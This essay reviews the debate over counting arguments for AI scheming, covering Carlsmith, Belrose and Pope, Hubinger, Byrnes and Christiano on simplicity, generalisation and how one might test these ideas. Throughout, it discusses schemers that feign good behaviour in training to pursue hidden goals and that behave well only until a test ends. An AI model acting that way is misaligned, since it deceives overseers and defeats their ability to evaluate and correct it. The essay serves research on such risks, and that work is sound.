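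Optimism about generalisation is the view that an AI trained in this way will stay honest on questions whose answers nobody can check. It is attractive because "answer as well as you can" seems a simpler rule than "work out what people would say". Christiano has the impression that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some such method to work. He gives two main reasons for doubt.

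- The training answers may contain predictable errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers repeat a common misconception. The honest policy gets all 1,000 wrong by the standard of the training data, while a good model of people gets them right. The instrumental policy then has the lower loss, and the honest one does not quite fit.
- An AI whose task involves predicting people already has most of what it needs for the instrumental policy. To answer honestly, it may have to learn a new way of translating its own model of the world into human language.

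In a follow-up, he adds that an AI might first translate what it knows into human concepts and then answer from those alone. This would lose any information that human concepts or observations leave out.

These doubts concern the training loss of two particular policies and how easily gradient descent can build each one, and they do not depend on how many dishonest policies there are. Christiano says he wants to find the simplest case in which the intended policy is hard to get, but he does not conclude that the method must fail.

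### The same count applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They replaced "schemer" in the strict argument with "model that overfits", meaning one that fits its training data but does badly on new examples. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. The argument then implies that SGD should select a model that overfits, because there are "more" of them. Since trained networks usually generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is unsound.

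One example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every pair. The network was trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of these right, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets at least half of the other problems right. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits the training problems, we would never see a network learn to add, but this one generalised to problems it had not seen.

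The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions that fit the training data. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and, with suitably scaled settings, never worse. The poisoned solutions show that networks can represent functions that fit but generalise badly, so we can't defend the argument by assuming otherwise.

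This is a decisive objection to counting every function equally, but it does not show that a random choice among fitting solutions would fail. Guess and Check chooses randomly among fitting weight settings, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it did far better than chance on new images. The mistake in the count is to give each function the same probability, when some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others.

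Belrose and Pope apply the same criticism to the hazy argument. There are "lots of ways" to overfit while doing well in training, so anyone reasoning this way would have given overfitting substantial weight too.

### The principle of indifference

According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people design them to land evenly. It can also give contradictory answers. If we divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

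*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| What we choose at random | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|
| The two ends of the chord | 1/3 |
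| A point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to the radius there | 1/2 |
| The middle of the chord, anywhere inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three methods seem fair, and the question has no answer until we know how the chord was chosen. A count of an AI's possible goals has the same problem, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In the single-unit network, "always yes" had a 50% chance when we counted functions but 71% when we counted by random weights.

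In the comments, a reader objected that almost any way of measuring the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless it included specific information favouring them. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about ways of counting. The author added that evolution easily produces legs, even though very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

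The comparison shows why a trait's share of a large space of possibilities is a poor guide to how often selection will produce it. It is less reassuring about scheming, because natural selection can favour legs for helping an animal to survive, whereas a successful schemer earns as much reward in training as an AI with the intended goal. Something other than the reward would have to make training favour one over the other. The author accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the further they are from how developers train AI.

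In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges criticises Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds, and compares their reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise by chance. On this view, the size of the space of possible minds does not matter, because developers do not draw minds from it at random. They start from existing systems and from data that people produced, and they can study each system before building the next.

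This reply works well against claims about all possible minds, such as the claim Gyges quotes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". It is weaker against the barn example, which concerns only motives that would produce the trained behaviour. Human data may make some of those motives much more likely than others, but we would still need to know which ones.

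### Do AI systems have goals to count?

Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could then count goals without also counting functions, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

Belrose and Pope reject this response because they think training gives an AI many context-dependent habits, and that "goal" is a label people apply to patterns in its behaviour. They doubt that SGD would build a general planner with a separate slot for almost any goal, since such a planner would be less efficient than one specialised for its task. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans as strategically as people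 do might be similar. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems have goals only in a loose sense.

The disagreement matters for scheming, but settling it would not tell us how an AI behaves under new conditions. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the small black dots around it are flies, "snap at flies" and "snap at black dots" feed it equally well, so evolution does not favour either rule. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution and SGD only have to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet. That answer holds only if those situations resemble the ones in which selection took place. A frog moved to a place full of inedible black dots would go hungry if it snapped at black dots but not if it snapped at flies, whether or not it has a real inner goal.

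### Counting programs

Hubinger's main objection is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. He thinks we should count algorithms, the procedures a model might use to produce its answers, and that this count correctly predicts generalisation. His example is a set of points on a straight line. Many different programs compute the line, although there may seem to be only one way to learn it and many ways to memorise the points. We can take the shortest program and add any number of comments or unused bits.

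Suppose every program has exactly 1,000 bits and ignores any it doesn't need. If a program for the line needs 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute the line. If storing the training points in a table takes 400 bits, the other 600 can determine the output everywhere else, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ memorising programs. These may compute almost 2⁶⁰⁰ different functions, whereas the line is only one function, but the programs that compute the line still outnumber the memorising programs by 2³⁰⁰ to 1.

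The same method can still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a later comment on Belrose and Pope's post, argues that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next can serve as the goal. Suppose an AI with the intended goal needs 30 bits to specify it. A schemer leaves those bits free but needs s extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to behave well in training. If the two programs are otherwise alike, schemers outnumber non-schemers by

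2^(30 − s) to 1

If scheming takes s = 10 bits to carry out, schemers outnumber non-schemers by about a million to one. At s = 50, the ratio is reversed. Which group is larger depends only on whether the intended goal takes more bits to specify than scheming takes to carry out.

Byrnes thinks scheming should require little beyond what a powerful AI already has, because we are already assuming that it can plan and deceive. He accepts that deception also takes more computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story. This is evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak. Zack M. Davis, whose questions Byrnes was answering, had asked what counting adds once we weight each possibility by its simplicity. In the calculation above, it adds very little, because the result depends only on the number of free bits.

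Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. A capable AI has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so a simpler goal saves only some of the weights used to point to one of those concepts. If the AI knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, it needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. If each bit takes one weight, a simpler goal saves no more than about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. He thinks the extra reasoning needed for scheming matters more.

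Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favours simpler solutions. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, as it does when counting programs, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for a large language model.

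### Is an algorithm well defined?

Belrose denied that program length is the right basis for reasoning about neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose also doubted that there is always a definite fact about which algorithm a network is running, or that we can count algorithms separately from the network and the function it computes.

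Hubinger replied that program length was only a simple illustration, and that he could also count programs of a fixed size. His requirement was that any sensible way of counting should at least predict that networks generalise. He said he would be happy to count weight settings instead, but thought researchers didn't understand them well enough. Belrose answered that a calculation using the actual distribution of starting weights would no longer rely on indifference, so it would not really be a counting argument.

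By this point, part of the dispute was about terminology. Belrose and Hubinger both accept that counting functions equally is wrong and that the distribution over weights matters, but they still disagree about what that distribution implies for scheming. Belrose pointed out that the Gaussian process approximation already describes very wide networks and asked for a counting argument based on it. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to connect such low-level properties with something like deception.

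Researchers can sometimes identify the exact algorithm a small network uses, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. "Algorithm" can therefore have a clear meaning in a particular case, but this does not show that we can sort the possible algorithms of a large language model into schemers and non-schemers and add up their probabilities.

### What good test scores rule out

Carlsmith accepts that his hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting before the evidence came in, and he thinks this would have been reasonable. If we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems sensible to think he may well have eaten Chinese food. If we then learn that he once played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we have learned that he likes golf, but not much about his taste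 in food.

The comparison makes a fair point about how evidence transfers from one question to another, but restaurants are much easier to count than ways of becoming a schemer. It also leaves out a possibility that Carlsmith discusses later. If we had seen Bob seek out Mexican restaurants in another town full of Chinese ones, we would have learned something about his taste. The success of neural networks could similarly be evidence against scheming, if whatever leads SGD away from overfitting also leads it away from scheming.

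To make this case, we need to say what the common feature is. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favour either side. Another is a preference for similar behaviour in training and afterwards, but in one sense a schemer is consistent too, since it pursues the same goal throughout. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest a preference for functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. This would count against a schemer, which would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. These claims are more relevant than any count of solutions because they are about the actual bias of neural networks. But Belrose and Pope do not test them on a model capable of scheming, and the claims are weak support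 for their conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Another objection is that good generalisation was an engineering achievement. Early attempts at training often failed, and people kept the methods that worked. When a model generalises badly, developers can add the missing kind of data and try again. Their eventual success does not show that it was wrong to expect problems at first, and nobody has yet done the same work for scheming. This objection is partly right, but engineering can't explain all good generalisation. Earlier trial and error produced Inception's architecture, but even the plain fully connected network that Zhang and colleagues trained did much better than chance on new images without explicit regularisation.

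A more serious limitation is that ordinary test scores cannot separate two rules that give the same answers on the test set. In the addition example, a network that guessed evenly among the 19,999 sums would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right. One correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the network adds rather than guesses by 19,999, and two multiply them by about 400 million. But when an honest AI and one that says what people would believe give the same answer to a question, a correct answer multiplies the odds between them by 1. We therefore learn nothing about which policy an AI has from even 10,000 correct answers to such questions.

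Good test scores are therefore overwhelming evidence that a network does not behave arbitrarily on new inputs, but they are no direct evidence against a competent schemer. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, which found that models' ordinary test scores usually remain good predictors of their scores on data that look fairly different. This is useful evidence about ordinary changes in conditions, but it does not cover tests designed to distinguish between two rules a model might have learned. On one such test, HANS, copies of BERT with nearly equal ordinary scores differed widely.

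Davis draws a more hopeful lesson from CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in a few per cent of levels largely fixed the agents' behaviour. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those extra levels, but the agents mostly learned to get the coin. This is good evidence that a little of the right data can rule out a simple wrong rule without leading to a bizarre one. Byrnes replies that CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme. An AI that could scheme would collect the coin wherever it was for as long as that served its purpose, so almost any goal would fit the extra levels too.

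### What each side would have to measure

Those who expect schemers need to show that gradient descent favours them over honest models that fit equally well. One approach would follow Soligo and colleagues, who compared a narrow and a general version of the same bad behaviour. Researchers could train one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to play along to serve a hidden goal, until both had the same training loss. They could then compare how large a change to the weights each version needs, how well it tolerates noise, and in which direction it changes with further ordinary training. The results might depend on how the researchers created the schemer, so they would need to try several methods.

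Carlsmith also points out that if training picks the simplest possible goal whatever path it takes, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Most accounts of scheming instead expect a goal related to the training task, such as acquiring gold things for ever. The wrong rules that researchers have found so far, such as running right in CoinRun, were closely related to what earned reward. This evidence favours accounts in which the path of training matters, although it comes from agents that could not scheme.

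Those who think scheming is very unlikely need to name the bias that prevents it and test that bias on cases where the outcome is not already known. The bias should also explain known failures of generalisation. Someone who assumed only that models tend to generalise as people want would not have predicted that CoinRun agents would ignore the coin, or that training on insecure code could make a model broadly misaligned.

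Christiano's two policies are easier to test, because researchers can use questions whose answers they can check while pretending they cannot. For example, they could train a language model that knows French to answer questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French texts, then ask it whether the writer sounds angry or sad and have French speakers check the answers. The model would probably not generalise well from this training alone. It might do better if researchers also rewarded answers about tone that merely sound plausible to someone who knows no French, because honestly giving its best guess could then be the simplest policy that fits all the training. Correct answers about tone would then support optimism about generalisation, at least for models and questions of this kind.

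Some recent work studies selection directly instead of counting solutions. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* considers which patterns of thinking gain influence over an AI's actions during training. A pattern's influence is how much the actions would have differed without it. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental problem as "generalization without room for mistakes", since an AI may not have a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm until after deployment. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he distinguishes the problem of AI systems that fake good behaviour from the problem of ensuring that honest ones generalise safely on the first try that matters. Experiments like the French test could help with the second problem, but they are less useful for the first, because an AI that recognises a test can behave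 well until it is over.
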